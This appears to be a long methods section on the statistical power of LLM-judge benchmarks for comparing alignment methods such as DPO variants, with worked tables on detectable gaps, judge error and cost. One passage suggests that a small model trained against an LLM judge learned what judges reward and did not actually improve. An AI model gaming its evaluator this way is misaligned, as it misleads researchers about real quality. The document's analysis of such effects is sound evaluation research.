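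Using a panel can reveal disagreement between judges that a single judge cannot, which is part of Messing's case for spreading verdicts across several. Suppose three judges give B win rates of 52%, 55% and 58%. If they represent the judges that researchers might reasonably have used, the 95% interval for the average runs from 47.5% to 62.5%, however many prompts each has scored. This interval doesn't account for any bias that all such judges share.

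Averaging gives a poor judge as much influence as a good one. Xu, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *A Judge-Aware Ranking Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models without Ground Truth*, give each judge k its own discrimination, γ:

P(judge k prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−γₖ(θ_A − θ_B)))

A judge with a γ near zero chooses almost at random and barely affects the ranking. When two models are closely matched, the information in a verdict is proportional to γ², so a judge with half the discrimination provides a quarter as much. In simulations with judges of unequal quality, the ordinary Bradley–Terry model's 95% intervals contained the true values less often as data accumulated. The weighted model's intervals were narrower and still contained the true values close to 95% of the time.

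However, γ measures how sharply a judge follows the ranking that the panel implies, which may differ from the ranking people would give. If most judges score long answers higher, those that do so most consistently receive the most weight. γ is also less informative when researchers compare only two training methods, because the judge with the most lopsided verdicts automatically receives the largest γ. Researchers should estimate the weights on a wider range of models and check them against human labels.

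### Reliability statistics that describe the responses

Zhu (2026) shows in *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* why assessing a judge from its own verdicts, to avoid the expense of human labels, can fail. Claude Haiku 4.5 marked short science answers against ten-point checklists, and Zhu calculated KR-20, a standard measure of how consistently a test's parts rank the people who take it. KR-20 was 0.5223 for the judge's verdicts and 0.5231 for the correct ones, so it barely distinguished between them.

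KR-20 divides the variation in verdicts among responses, checklist points and a remainder. A single judge with one set of instructions adds no separate source of variation, so its errors are mixed into these three parts. In simulations with the judge's error rate fixed at 4.7%, Zhu moved KR-20 from 0.01 to 0.68 just by changing how much the responses differed in quality. Zhu raises a similar objection to Choi and colleagues' use of 0.7 as a threshold for a judge's marginal reliability, although they varied the instructions, which does provide some information about the judge.

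The correct labels revealed a bias that KR-20 had not detected. The judge credited answers with 10.4% of the points they lacked and rejected only 0.1% of the points they contained. That leniency would raise the score of a method that trained models to write plausible but wrong statements.

Overall agreement with people can also hide where a judge errs. *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* (Cong, Hahn and colleagues, 2026) compared 17 judges with human raters on SummEval. The two groups' estimates of summary quality correlated at 0.37, but their measures of which cases were hard to rate correlated at only 0.15. The judges had particular trouble with factual consistency.

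*ALTRA-TEST* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) directly tests whether a judge can replace a human annotator. It replaces one human label per item with the judge's and checks whether agreement within the group falls by more than a set margin. About 100 items were often enough for the test. Judges passed in 35% of 201 combinations of judge and dataset, or 47% with the best instructions for each. But a judge that passes could still favour one of two similar methods by a few points.

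### Correcting many verdicts with a few human labels

Instead of deciding whether to trust the judge, researchers can measure its error on a small sample and correct the rest. This approach is called prediction-powered inference. People and the judge both compare A and B on n randomly chosen prompts, and the judge alone compares them on N others. The corrected win rate is

H + λ(J_N − J_n)

where H is the human win rate on the n prompts, J_n is the judge's win rate on the same prompts, and J_N is its win rate on the others. Any constant bias is present in both J_N and J_n, so it cancels. The weight λ sets how strongly the judge's verdicts influence the result.

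Suppose people give B a 50% win rate on 300 prompts, while the judge gives it 56% on those prompts and 55% on 10,000 others. With a λ of 0.36, the corrected win rate is 50 + 0.36 × (55 − 56), or 49.6%, which no longer includes the judge's 5- or 6-point bias.

Chen, Guo and Li (2026), in *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference*, show that with the best λ, the variance is

(variance of one human verdict / n) × (1 − ρ² × N/(n + N))

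where ρ is the correlation between human and judge verdicts. When N is much larger than n, the number of human labels needed falls by a fraction ρ². For two-way verdicts that split about evenly, ρ is twice the rate of agreement minus 1.

| Judge–human agreement | Correlation (ρ) | Human labels saved | Labels to detect a 55% win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 0% | 785 |
| 68% | 0.36 | 13% | 683 |
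| 75% | 0.50 | 25% | 589 |
| 80% | 0.60 | 36% | 502 |
| 90% | 0.80 | 64% | 283 |
| 95% | 0.90 | 81% | 149 |

Even a judge that agrees with most human votes does little to reduce the number of votes needed. In *Accelerating Unbiased LLM Evaluation via Synthetic Feedback*, Zhou, Song and Zanette (2025) measured a reduction of 12.2% on Arena votes with GPT-4 as the judge, and 24.8% with a reward model they trained on votes about other models. A newer judge may not do much better. In *Do More Predictions Improve Statistical Inference?* (2026), GPT-5.2 agreed with 68.34% of human preferences, which corresponds to a reduction of about 13% if ties are ignored. Voters often disagree with one another, and no judge can predict those differences.

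If people grade each model's responses separately, the saving depends on how well the judge predicts the difference between two models' grades on the same prompt. In *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?*, Gao, Sicilia and Shi (2026) base their measure of a judge's usefulness on this correlation. A judge that separates good responses from bad ones may still predict small differences between sibling models poorly, so researchers should estimate the correlation ρ from a pilot on the methods they intend to compare.

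Another correction suits pass-or-fail scoring. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) uses human labels to estimate the judge's sensitivity, the share of good responses it passes, and its specificity, the share of bad ones it fails. The corrected pass rate is

(observed pass rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

If both rates are 90%, the correction changes an observed pass rate of 58% to 60%. The division also increases random error, by a quarter in this case, and uncertainty in the two rates adds more. The correction assumes that the judge makes the same errors on the new responses as on the labelled ones. If B's longer answers make the judge more lenient, labels collected only on A's answers won't correct that bias.

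Researchers may not need an elaborate estimator. Liu, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores*, sorted responses into ten groups by the judge's score, drew human labels from each group in proportion to its size, and averaged the labels. The judge affects only which responses people see, so its bias cannot shift the expected result. In the paper's main tests, adding the best fixed correction within groups reduced the squared error by only another 1% to 5%.

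### Separating models or agreeing with people

These corrections aim to match human judgment. Supporters of the second view choose items by how sharply they separate models, which can move results away from human judgment. If B produces longer answers and the judge favors length, the prompts where the answers differ most in length may separate the two methods best. Selecting those prompts would raise statistical power but also increase the bias.

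Gutierrez, Schwarz and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Model Benchmarks with Pairwise Preferences*, instead chose question weights so that the weighted score put pairs of models in the preferred order. They learned a weight for each of 21,065 questions from the Open LLM Leaderboard, then tested the weights on models they had not used to learn them. The table shows the share of pairs of models with at least 70 billion parameters that each method ordered correctly for helpfulness, as measured by two reward models.

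| Method | First reward model (ArmoRM) | Second reward model (GPT2) |
|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 54% | 48% |
| *tinyBenchmarks* | 54% | 49% |
| Best single task | 68% | 62% |
| Learned weights | 78% | 62% |

The poor result for *tinyBenchmarks* is weak evidence against choosing items that separate models, because Maia Polo and colleagues designed it to reproduce the full benchmark's scores. When Zhou, Huang and colleagues selected the most informative items, agreement with human votes rose sharply, though they tested only seven models. A benchmark can therefore both separate models and agree with human votes.

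Gutierrez and colleagues also took their preference data from reward models scoring responses to IFEval, not from people. Their weights may reproduce the reward models' biases, and with the second reward model the weights did no better than the best single task. The method needed about 1,000 models and 5,000 questions, although in hindsight 20 well-chosen models would have been enough. Those models differed from one another far more than two DPO variants do.

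Unequal weights also reduce precision. If a tenth of 1,000 items receive half the total weight, and all items are equally noisy, the benchmark is only as precise as one with 360 equally weighted items. This loss of precision is worthwhile when the weights bring the score closer to what people value. Researchers can check whether they do by collecting human labels on a random sample of prompts before choosing prompts that separate the methods. If one method's advantage is larger on the chosen prompts than on the random sample, the selection has changed what the benchmark measures.

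## How current benchmarks and leaderboards measure up

Papers on alignment methods mostly use three benchmarks in which a language model is the judge. MT-Bench has 80 two-turn questions, so the judge grades 160 responses per model. AlpacaEval 2 has 805 prompts, and its reference responses come from GPT-4 Turbo (*Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations*, 2025). *From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks* (Li, Chiang and colleagues, 2024) introduced Arena-Hard v0.1, which has 500 prompts. The judge compares each response with one from an early version of GPT-4 on a five-point scale, then repeats the comparison with the order reversed, giving 1,000 verdicts per model.

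All three are old for this field, but papers from 2026 still use them. *Sharpness-Aware Minimization in Logit Space Efficiently Enhances Direct Preference Optimization* (Luo, Deng and colleagues, 2026) uses all three. The official AlpacaEval 2 leaderboard has not changed since December 2024, according to *What is AlpacaEval?*, a glossary entry from the software vendor Klu. Researchers now use the AlpacaEval 2 prompts mainly to compare models they have trained themselves.

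Arena-Hard v2 has 500 hard prompts, mostly technical, and 250 creative-writing prompts. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) reports results on the two sets separately. IFEval, which uses a program to check responses, has 541 prompts. IFBench, a newer test of the same kind with less familiar requirements, has about 300.

### The smallest gaps these benchmarks can detect

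The table gives the minimum detectable effect for two methods that each have one score on the benchmark.

| Benchmark | Items | Score assumed | Standard error of one score | Detectable gap, unpaired | Detectable gap, paired |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench, average grade | 80 | 7.6 out of 10 | 0.17 | 0.66 | 0.47 |
| MT-Bench questions, scored as wins and losses | 80 | 50% | 5.6 points | 22.1 points | 15.7 points |
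| AlpacaEval 2 | 805 | 50% | 1.8 points | 7.0 points | 4.9 points |
| Arena-Hard v0.1, or v2 hard prompts | 500 | 50% | 2.2 points | 8.9 points | 6.3 points |
| Arena-Hard v2, creative writing | 250 | 50% | 3.2 points | 12.5 points | 8.9 points |
| IFEval | 541 | 75% | 1.9 points | 7.4 points | 5.2 points |
| RewardBench | 2,985 | 85% | 0.7 points | 2.6 points | 1.8 points |

These figures assume independent items, one response per item and a single planned test. They leave out run-to-run variation. The paired column uses Wang's rule for right-or-wrong tests, which amounts to assuming a correlation of 0.5 between the two models' results. That correlation is a guess for judged benchmarks. The first row also assumes that a model's average grade has a standard deviation of 1.5 points across questions.

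With one response per prompt, none of the judged benchmarks can reliably detect a win-rate gap much under 5 points when scores are near 50%. Errors are smaller at lower scores, so at a win rate of 11%, which is common for small models on AlpacaEval 2, the detectable gap falls to 4.4 points in an unpaired comparison and 3.1 in a paired one. But a difference in ability that produces a 5-point gap near 50% produces only about a 2-point gap near 11%.

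IFEval can report the share of prompts on which a model met every requirement or the share of individual requirements it met. The second measure uses more data points, but a prompt's requirements all apply to the same response, so the measure's standard error should be clustered by prompt.

RewardBench looks far more precise than the others, but it tests whether a model can pick the better of two existing responses. It can be used on a model trained with DPO because the model's probabilities relative to the starting model imply a score for any response. However, a model that chooses well between responses may not write good ones.

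### Eleven models with printed errors

*ConfPO* (Yoon, Yoon and colleagues, 2025) proposes a variant of SimPO that trains only on the parts of a response to which the model gave a low probability. The paper compares it with nine other methods and the fine-tuned starting model in four settings, and an appendix gives an error for every score. The paper labels the AlpacaEval 2 errors as standard deviations, but they appear to be standard errors. For example, DPO on the Mistral base model won 16.0% of comparisons with a printed error of 1.3 points, which matches the standard error for 805 comparisons, √(0.16 × 0.84 / 805).

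Each setting ranks eleven models by raw win rate, which gives ten neighbouring pairs. The table shows how many of these pairs have a gap larger than 1.96 standard errors of the difference.

| Setting | Neighbouring pairs | Resolved, unpaired | Resolved, if correlation is 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, base | 10 | 2 | 3 |
| Mistral 7B, instruct | 10 | 1 | 2 |
| Llama 3 8B, base | 10 | 4 | 4 |
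| Llama 3 8B, instruct | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| All four | 40 | 7 | 9 |

Three of the resolved pairs in each column separate the starting model from the lowest-ranked method. Of the 36 pairs that compare two methods, four are resolved without pairing and six with it. This is a lower rate than Kotawala found among unrelated models on a public leaderboard.

AlpacaEval 2 is better at separating methods whose scores are far apart. On the Mistral base model, SimPO beat DPO by 7.4 points and KTO trailed it by 7.7, and both gaps are well over three standard errors. The benchmark can sort these methods into rough groups, but it can't reliably rank all eleven.

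ConfPO scored higher than SimPO, the method it modifies, in all four settings, by 3.3, 1.1, 7.0 and 0.6 points. Only the 7-point lead, on the Llama base model, is statistically significant in an unpaired test, and there ConfPO's responses were 52% longer than SimPO's. Controlling for length reduced that lead to 1.3 points, so most of it may come from longer responses.

The Arena-Hard intervals in the same appendix contain copying errors. ConfPO has the interval 15.1 to 18.0 in every setting, although its scores run from 16.9% to 32.8%. Of the 44 intervals, 10 do not contain their own score, but the rest are usable. In the Llama instruct setting, leaving out ConfPO, only one of the nine gaps between neighbouring scores is significant, the one between ORPO and the starting model.

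### Gains in other papers

Luo and colleagues report no error estimates in their main tables. They modified three training methods to favour solutions where small changes to the model's last layer barely affect the loss. The modification raised raw win rates on AlpacaEval 2 by 0.7 points for DPO, 0.3 for SLiC-HF and 3.7 for CPO. On Arena-Hard, the gains were 4.1, 2.0 and 2.2 points, in the same order. By the formulas above, assuming a correlation of 0.5, only CPO's gain on AlpacaEval 2 and DPO's gain on Arena-Hard are significant. The MT-Bench gains of 0.17 to 0.30 are all below the detectable gap.

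Small gains can be convincing if they all favor the same method. The paper compares nine pairs of trained models, including those for two further datasets, and the modified version scored higher in every pair. If the modification had no effect, it would win all nine by chance once in 512 times. However, the modification has an extra setting, and three values of it were tested. Even if the modification had no effect, the best of three runs would beat a single run of the original three times in four, and would win all nine comparisons about 7.5% of the time.

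The paper's results for the other values show that this concern is real. On one dialogue dataset, plain DPO beat the starting model 70.5% of the time. The modified version beat it 69.5%, 72.3% and 68.5% of the time with the three values, and the main results use the 72.3% figure.

*Alignment Through Meta-Weighted Online Sampling* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) proposes MetaAPO, which combines existing preference data with fresh responses from the model being trained, and compares it with twelve other methods. On Llama 3.1 8B, MetaAPO won 47.5% of AlpacaEval 2 comparisons, against 45.3% for PPO and 37.3% for SimPO, the best of the methods that used only existing data. The lead over SimPO is far larger than the noise. But if the results for MetaAPO and PPO on the same prompts have a correlation of 0.5, the 95% interval for the lead over PPO includes zero, running from −1.3 to 5.6 points.

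The second result is more useful than it looks, because MetaAPO needed 42% fewer fresh annotations than the standard online methods and would be worth using even if it only matched them. The interval nearly rules out a loss of more than 1.3 points, but it accounts only for item sampling, and each method probably had just one training run. Claims of equal quality at lower cost need an interval like this one, and many papers could support such a claim more convincingly than a claim of higher quality.

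Some benchmarks in current use are much smaller. In *Rewarding Better Thinking for LLM Preference Alignment*, Liu, Guo and colleagues (2026) reward a model for covering a checklist of considerations while it reasons. One of their three tests, Vicuna Eval, appears to have 80 prompts, since every percentage on it is a multiple of 1.25. Adding the checklist reward to DAPO, a reinforcement learning method, gave between 8 and 13 more wins than losses, depending on the base model. With seven ties out of 80, statistical significance requires 17 more wins than losses. None of the paper's 25 comparisons on this test reaches it.

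The paper's summary figure averages the difference between wins and losses over all three tests. The other two appear to have 200 prompts each, so the smallest and noisiest test gets a third of the weight. A difference in this average needs to be around 9 points to be significant, and the checklist reward's gains over DAPO were between 7.7 and 10.9. (Wins minus losses is twice the preference margin, so these gains correspond to margins of about 4 to 5 points.)

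### The same method in two papers

Scores from different papers are rarely on the same scale, even when the benchmark has the same name. Yoon et al. and Luo et al. both tested DPO models trained from the same fine-tuned Mistral checkpoint on UltraFeedback preference data.

| Method | AlpacaEval 2, Yoon | AlpacaEval 2, Luo | Arena-Hard v0.1, Yoon | Arena-Hard v0.1, Luo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 16.0% | 11.0% | 10.4% | 19.0% |
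| SLiC-HF | 11.3% | 9.0% | 7.3% | 19.1% |
| CPO | 11.4% | 8.1% | 6.9% | 19.2% |

DPO's score differs by 5 points between the papers on AlpacaEval 2 and by nearly 9 on Arena-Hard. The models come from separate training runs, and Luo and colleagues used GPT-4.1 as the Arena-Hard judge. DPO's lead also changed, which is more worrying than the change in its score. On Arena-Hard, it beat the other two methods by at least 3 points in one paper and was level with them in the other. These numbers don't show how much of the change comes from the judge and how much from training. Researchers should never compare a new method's score with a rival's score copied from another paper.

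### Error bars against a fixed baseline

On AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard, a model's error bar describes the uncertainty in its win rate against a fixed baseline. Leaderboard readers usually want to compare two listed models with each other, and the two models' error bars do not contain enough information for that.

The general reason, according to Wang, is that when B and B′ are similar to each other and very different from the baseline, the difference between B and the baseline varies much more from prompt to prompt than the difference between B and B′. Suppose each beats the baseline on about half of 500 prompts. Each score has a standard error of 2.2 points, regardless of how often the verdicts on B and B′ agree. If the verdicts differ on 10% of prompts, the difference between the scores has a standard error of √(0.10/500), or 1.4 points. If they differ on 40%, the standard error is 2.8 points.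 A 4-point gap is significant in the first case but not in the second, though the leaderboard would look the same in both.

Publishing the verdict on every prompt lets anyone calculate a paired error for any two models. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Arena-Hard-Auto* does this for 72 models and all 500 prompts. The models ranked third to fifth score 71.6%, 71.5% and 71.4%. A gap of 0.1 percentage points on 500 prompts equals half a prompt. Even if the per-prompt difference between two models had a variance of only 0.1, confirming a gap that small would take about 785,000 prompts.

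### Why overlapping intervals are not a test

Many readers compare two models by checking whether their 95% intervals overlap. If both scores have a standard error of s, the intervals separate only when the gap exceeds 2 × 1.96 × s, or 3.92s. An unpaired test requires a gap of only 2.77s, and a paired test with a correlation of 0.5 requires 1.96s. Requiring the intervals to separate lowers the false-positive rate from 5% to about 0.6% for independent scores, but it also greatly reduces power. Reaching 80% power this way takes 2.9 times as many items as that paired test.

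In the Llama instruct setting, the Arena-Hard confidence intervals for ORPO (23.8 to 27.4) and its starting model (20.3 to 23.9) overlap slightly. But the 3.5-point gap between their scores is 2.7 standard errors of the difference, which gives a p-value of about 0.007 even without a paired analysis.

The opposite shortcut is to call a difference significant when one model's score lies outside the other's interval. This gives a false positive rate of 17% for independent scores, and matches the intended rate only when the correlation between the scores is 0.5.

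Arena-Hard's intervals are also surprisingly narrow. DPO scores 10.4% on the Mistral base model, with an interval of 9.4 to 11.7. If each of the 500 prompts were scored as a simple win or loss, the interval would be about 7.7 to 13.1. On the 250 creative-writing prompts of Arena-Hard v2, Athene-V2-Chat scores 24.2% with an interval of about 2 points on each side, compared with 5.3 points under simple win-or-loss scoring.

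Part of the difference is legitimate, because graded verdicts vary less than wins and losses do. But Li and colleagues calculate the intervals by resampling individual verdicts, even though each prompt has two verdicts on the same pair of responses. Treating these as independent can make the interval too narrow by a factor of up to 1.4. Resampling whole prompts would fix this. The original paper also used only 100 resamples, so two or three values determine each end of a 95% interval.

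### Separability

Li and colleagues wanted a benchmark that distinguishes similar models, so they defined separability as the share of model pairs whose 95% intervals do not overlap. They calculated it for all 190 pairs of 20 leading models from April 2024.

| Benchmark | Separability | Pairs separated (of 190) |
|---|---|---|
| Arena-Hard v0.1 | 87.4% | 166 |
| Arena (human votes) | 85.8% | 163 |
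| AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | 83.2% | 158 |
| MT-Bench | 22.6% | 43 |

The large gap between MT-Bench and the other benchmarks is convincing. Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval 2 differ by only eight model pairs, and that difference depends partly on how each benchmark's confidence intervals were calculated.

Li and colleagues chose Arena-Hard's prompts to be informative. They began with 200,000 prompts from the Arena and grouped them into about 4,000 topics. GPT-4 Turbo gave each prompt one point for each of seven qualities it showed, such as specificity, complexity and the need for domain knowledge. They discarded prompts with fewer than six points and topics with a low average score, then drew two prompts from each of 250 topics.

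To check whether the search helped, they repeated it on WildChat, a separate collection of conversations, and compared the resulting 250 prompts with 250 random ones. The selected prompts had a separability of 86.7%, compared with 75.6% for the random ones, and a rank correlation with human votes of 0.915, compared with 0.455. Because the two sets were the same size, this is good evidence for the second view on a preference benchmark, but the models tested differ far more than two DPO variants do.

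A benchmark's separability depends on which models are being compared. In the Llama instruct setting of *ConfPO*, which has ten usable intervals, 23 of the 45 model pairs (51%) are separable by the same measure. Eight of those 23 pairs include the starting model. A developer choosing a benchmark to compare sibling models should calculate its separability on such models.

Separability also rises whenever the intervals narrow, even if they narrow because repeated verdicts were treated as independent. It rises just as much when a benchmark separates two models in the wrong order. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, an eight-billion-parameter Llama model scored 90.8% on creative writing in Arena-Hard v2, second only to o3, a much stronger OpenAI model, at 92.4%. The Llama model had been trained against a language model acting as a judge. It seems more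 likely that it learned what judges reward than that it writes almost as well as o3, and its narrow interval of 88.5% to 92.6% does not show which explanation is correct.

Li and colleagues therefore add a second measure, agreement with human votes. A pair of models scores 1 if the benchmark and the Arena both separate it in the same order, −1 if they separate it in opposite orders, and 0 if either fails to separate it. The average over all pairs cannot exceed 85.8%, the share of pairs that the Arena itself separates, yet the paper reports 90.9% for Arena-Hard. The calculation probably left out some of the unseparated pairs, so the figure is best read as agreement among pairs that could be compared.

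### How the Arena gets its intervals

The Arena fits the Bradley–Terry model to all the votes at once, without a baseline model, and rescales the abilities so that a 400-point lead means ten-to-one odds of winning. A 52% win rate corresponds to a lead of about 14 points.

The intervals are bootstrapped by resampling the votes and refitting every model's score many times, then taking the middle 95% of each model's scores. Comparing two models properly requires subtracting one score from the other within each repetition and taking the middle 95% of the results. Researchers cannot calculate those differences from the published intervals for single models.

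On the Arena, a model's rating has a standard error of about 3.5 points after 10,000 votes against evenly matched rivals. Detecting a difference between two such models with 80% power requires a true gap of nearly 14 points, equivalent to a 52% win rate. About 4,900 direct votes between the two would detect the same difference with the same power. Most of a model's Arena votes compare it with some third model, so they are less informative about the difference between the two, though they also help estimate the third model's rating.

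A Bradley–Terry score can also hide how two models fare against each other because, as Wang points out, it merges a model's record against a close rival with its record against everyone else. B could win most of its contests with B′ and still rank below it if B′ does better against weaker models.

### How easily the top ranks change

In April 2024, 27 of the 190 pairs of leading models on the Arena had overlapping confidence intervals, even though each model had more than 10,000 votes. A few votes can decide the order near the top of such a ranking.

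Suppose two models each have 10,000 votes and the first leads by 1 point. Removing about 29 of the leader's wins, or 0.3% of its votes, would erase the lead. This is unsurprising, because a 1-point lead is only a fifth of the standard error of the difference.

Statistically significant leads are fragile too. With 10,000 votes per model, a lead becomes significant at about 10 points, and removing about 280 well-chosen votes (2.8%) would erase it. With 100,000 votes per model, a lead of 3 points is significant, and removing under 1% would erase it. As votes accumulate, smaller leads become significant, and a smaller share of the votes can overturn them. Random votes would fall on both sides, so the danger comes from a small group of voters who have unusual tastes, or who recognise a model's style and deliberately vote for it.

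Developers can also gain an advantage by entering several versions of a model and publishing only the best result. If ten versions are equally good and each has 10,000 votes, the published result will be about 5 points too high on average. A method benefits from the same kind of luck when its inventors try many settings.

Most researchers who study alignment methods cannot use the Arena, because a laboratory with twenty variants of an eight-billion-parameter model cannot expect the public to cast thousands of votes on each.

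### Saturation

A benchmark is saturated for a group of models when most of its items no longer separate them. MT-Bench is the clearest case here. When Yang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 7B with thirteen methods, all the MT-Bench scores fell between 7.38 and 7.83. The starting model scored 7.71, higher than ten of the thirteen trained models. On AlpacaEval 2, with the same judge, all thirteen beat the starting model by 2 to 15 points.

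The fourteen MT-Bench scores have a standard deviation of 0.125. Under the assumptions in the first table, the scores of fourteen equally good models would have a standard deviation of about 0.12 from the choice of questions alone. The MT-Bench scores therefore provide no evidence that any method made this model better or worse.

MT-Bench was more useful for the weaker of the two starting models. MetaAPO raised Llama 3.1 8B's score from 6.63 to 7.56, a gain well above the detectable gap. Researchers therefore have to check whether MT-Bench is saturated for their own models.

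A benchmark can have a small standard error and still be poor at telling models apart when scores are near the ceiling. At a score of 95%, IFEval's standard error falls to 0.9 points and its paired detectable gap to 2.6, but a given difference in ability also moves the score much less. Detecting that difference takes about five times as many prompts as it would at 50%, assuming equally discriminating items.

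Benchmarks can also be too hard, which affects many of the small models in alignment research. Detecting the same difference in ability takes about 2.6 times as many prompts when a model wins 11% of its AlpacaEval 2 comparisons as when it wins half. Updating a benchmark for the strongest models makes this worse. Athene-V2-Chat beat the baseline 71.6% of the time on Arena-Hard v0.1 but scores 14.3% on the hard prompts of v2. The two scores aren't directly comparable because the prompts, baseline and scoring all changed, but the model went from near the top of the old version to near the floor of the new one. Models with eight billion parameters may score even lower. Researchers comparing such models can keep the newer prompts and replace the baseline with a model closer in ability to the ones they are testing.

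## A worked design: how many items, how hard, how much judging

Suppose a laboratory has a new variant of DPO and wants an 80% chance of detecting its advantage over the original if the true gap is 3 percentage points. Both methods start from the same model of about seven billion parameters and train on the same preference pairs. Each response to a benchmark item either passes or fails, so the gap is a difference in pass rates. The laboratory has to choose the number of training runs per method (R), the number of items (N), and the number of responses each trained model gives to each item (K).

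### One formula for all the noise

The variance of the estimated gap is

2 × run variance / R + data variance / N + 2 × answer variance / (N × R × K)

The first term, luck in training, falls only with more runs. The second, data noise, falls only with more items. The third, prediction noise, falls with more items, more runs or more answers.

The formula assumes that the items are independent draws from the population of interest and that every run of both methods answers the same items. It also assumes that runs are independent, that the two methods have equal run variance and are equally well tuned, and that a seed raises or lowers a model's pass rate evenly across items. If seeds also change which items a model passes, the formula needs another term that shrinks as N and R grow but not as K grows, so repeated answers help less than the figures below suggest. The formula does not account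 for judge bias.

Using the same seeds for both methods can shrink the first term. *From "Weak" Signals to Strong Models* (2026) compared two ways of merging the same trained components. Over three seeds, each method's score on a search task varied by 3.0 to 3.3 points, but the difference between the methods had a standard deviation of 0.40. Two separately trained DPO variants have far less in common than those two merges, so this design does not assume any reduction.

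### How many runs and items

This example assumes a run-to-run standard deviation of 1 point (a variance of 0.0001), a data variance of 0.05 and an answer variance of 0.15. With one run and one answer per item, item-level noise has a variance of 0.05 + 2 × 0.15 = 0.35, close to the 0.327 in Kotawala's worked example.

For 80% power, the gap must be at least 2.80 standard errors, so the standard error can be at most 1.07 points and the variance at most 0.000115. With one run per method, the first term alone is 0.0002, which exceeds that limit. Adding items or answers could then raise power to no more than 56%, even if the laboratory knew the run variance exactly.

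The table gives the number of items needed. The last two columns use a t-test, which has to estimate the run variance from the study's own runs.

| Runs per method | Run variance known, 1 answer | Run variance known, 4 answers | t-test, 1 answer | t-test, 4 answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | impossible | impossible | impossible | impossible |
| 2 | 13,600 | 5,970 | impossible | impossible |
| 3 | 3,130 | 1,560 | impossible | impossible |
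| 4 | 1,930 | 1,060 | 3,100 | 1,380 |
| 5 | 1,470 | 870 | 1,830 | 970 |
| 10 | 850 | 610 | 870 | 610 |

The t-test figures use the Welch–Satterthwaite approximation, which combines the run variance, estimated from a handful of runs, with the item variance, estimated from hundreds of items. With three runs per method, the t-test cannot reliably detect a difference smaller than 3.07 points, which is just above the target, although three runs look sufficient when the run variance is known. The three-run design with 3,130 items would have about 63% power.

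Sampling four answers per item instead of one halves the number of items needed with three runs per method, but reduces it by only about 30% with ten. Ten runs already provide ten answers per item from each method, since each run produces a new answer to every item.

### Judge errors and item difficulty

A judge that errs at random with probability e shrinks the gap, the run-to-run differences and the item-to-item differences by the same factor, 1 − 2e. The first two terms of the formula therefore keep their size relative to the gap. The third grows because the judge adds noise to every verdict. Measured on the scale of the true gap, the answer variance becomes

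answer variance + e(1 − e) / (1 − 2e)²

An error rate of 14% raises it from 0.15 to 0.38, and a rate of 30% raises it to 1.46.

Item difficulty also acts mainly through this term. In the two-parameter model with a discrimination of 1, items produce an answer variance of 0.15 when their difficulties have a standard deviation of 2 units around the models' ability. The baseline therefore already includes this spread, and a 3-point gap on these items corresponds to an ability gap of 0.2. If every item matched the models' ability, the same ability gap would produce a 5-point gap. The last row of the table assumes that run-to-run and item-to-item differences would grow in proportion.

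| Design with five runs per method, t-test | Items, 1 answer | Items, 4 answers |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline: no judge errors, difficulty spread of 2 units | 1,830 | 970 |
| Judge errs 14% of the time | 3,710 | 1,400 |
| Judge errs 30% of the time | 12,700 | 3,580 |
| No judge errors, no difficulty spread | 1,370 | 860 |

The spread of 2 units raises the number of items needed by about a third, compared with two-thirds when answer noise is the only noise. A poor judge raises that number far more. These figures assume that the judge errs independently on each answer.

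### When judges disagree about the methods

Judges may also differ in which method they favour, and adding items does not reduce the variation between judges in how they rate a particular system. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (Anand, 2026) measured this variation using 350,000 judgments of up to 59 systems by nine judges. When judges graded single responses from 0 to 5, one judge could not distinguish systems whose scores differed by less than 0.40 to 1.09 points, depending on the benchmark, even with unlimited items.

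Four judges agreed much better when they chose between a system's response and a fixed reference response, and Anand concludes that one judge is enough for such comparisons. That holds for systems as far apart as the eleven in this test, whose win rates ranged from 10% to 87%, but it does not follow for a 3-point gap. The judge term had a standard deviation of about 3.3 points per system, and that alone means a difference must reach 9.2 points to be significant.

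Judges probably treat two DPO variants more alike than they treat such varied systems. But if judges' preferences varied by even 1 point per method, the formula would gain a term as large as the run term, with the number of judges in place of R. One judge would then not be enough, however many items or runs the laboratory used, and five judges with five runs would need about 3,200 items even with both variances known. The laboratory can avoid this term by limiting its claim to one named judge. To claim that people in general would prefer the new method, it has to use several judges and check them against human labels.

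### What the design costs

Li puts the price of high-end GPU time at about $3 an hour. A DPO run on a model with seven billion parameters took about six hours on one GPU, or $18. Testing a model took up to half an hour, which for GSM8K's 1,319 problems comes to about a tenth of a cent per answer. Judging fees depend on the judge and the length of the responses, so take 1 cent per verdict as an assumption. The total is then

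2R × $18 + N × price of an item + 2NRK × price of an answer and its verdict

The table shows roughly the cheapest design that reaches 80% power with a t-test in each of five situations. Prompts are free except in the fourth row, and the judge makes no errors except in the third.

| Scoring | Runs per method | Items | Answers per item | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Program | 4 | 3,100 | 1 | $170 |
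| Judge at 1 cent | 5 | 1,830 | 1 | $380 |
| Judge at 1 cent, 14% errors | 6 | 2,650 | 1 | $570 |
| Judge at 1 cent, prompts at $5 each | 12 | 600 | 3 | $3,900 |
| People at $1 per verdict | 7 | 1,170 | 1 | $16,600 |

At these prices, the cost of training does not justify using a single run. When experts write the prompts, extra runs save money. In the fourth row, five runs with one answer per item would cost about $9,500, because the laboratory would have to buy 1,830 prompts. If a training run cost $1,800 instead of $18, the cheapest design with free prompts would have four runs per method, the fewest that can work.

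These costs leave out tuning. Trying 16 settings for each method would take 32 runs, or $576, about as much as the whole comparison in the third row.

### Comparing eight methods

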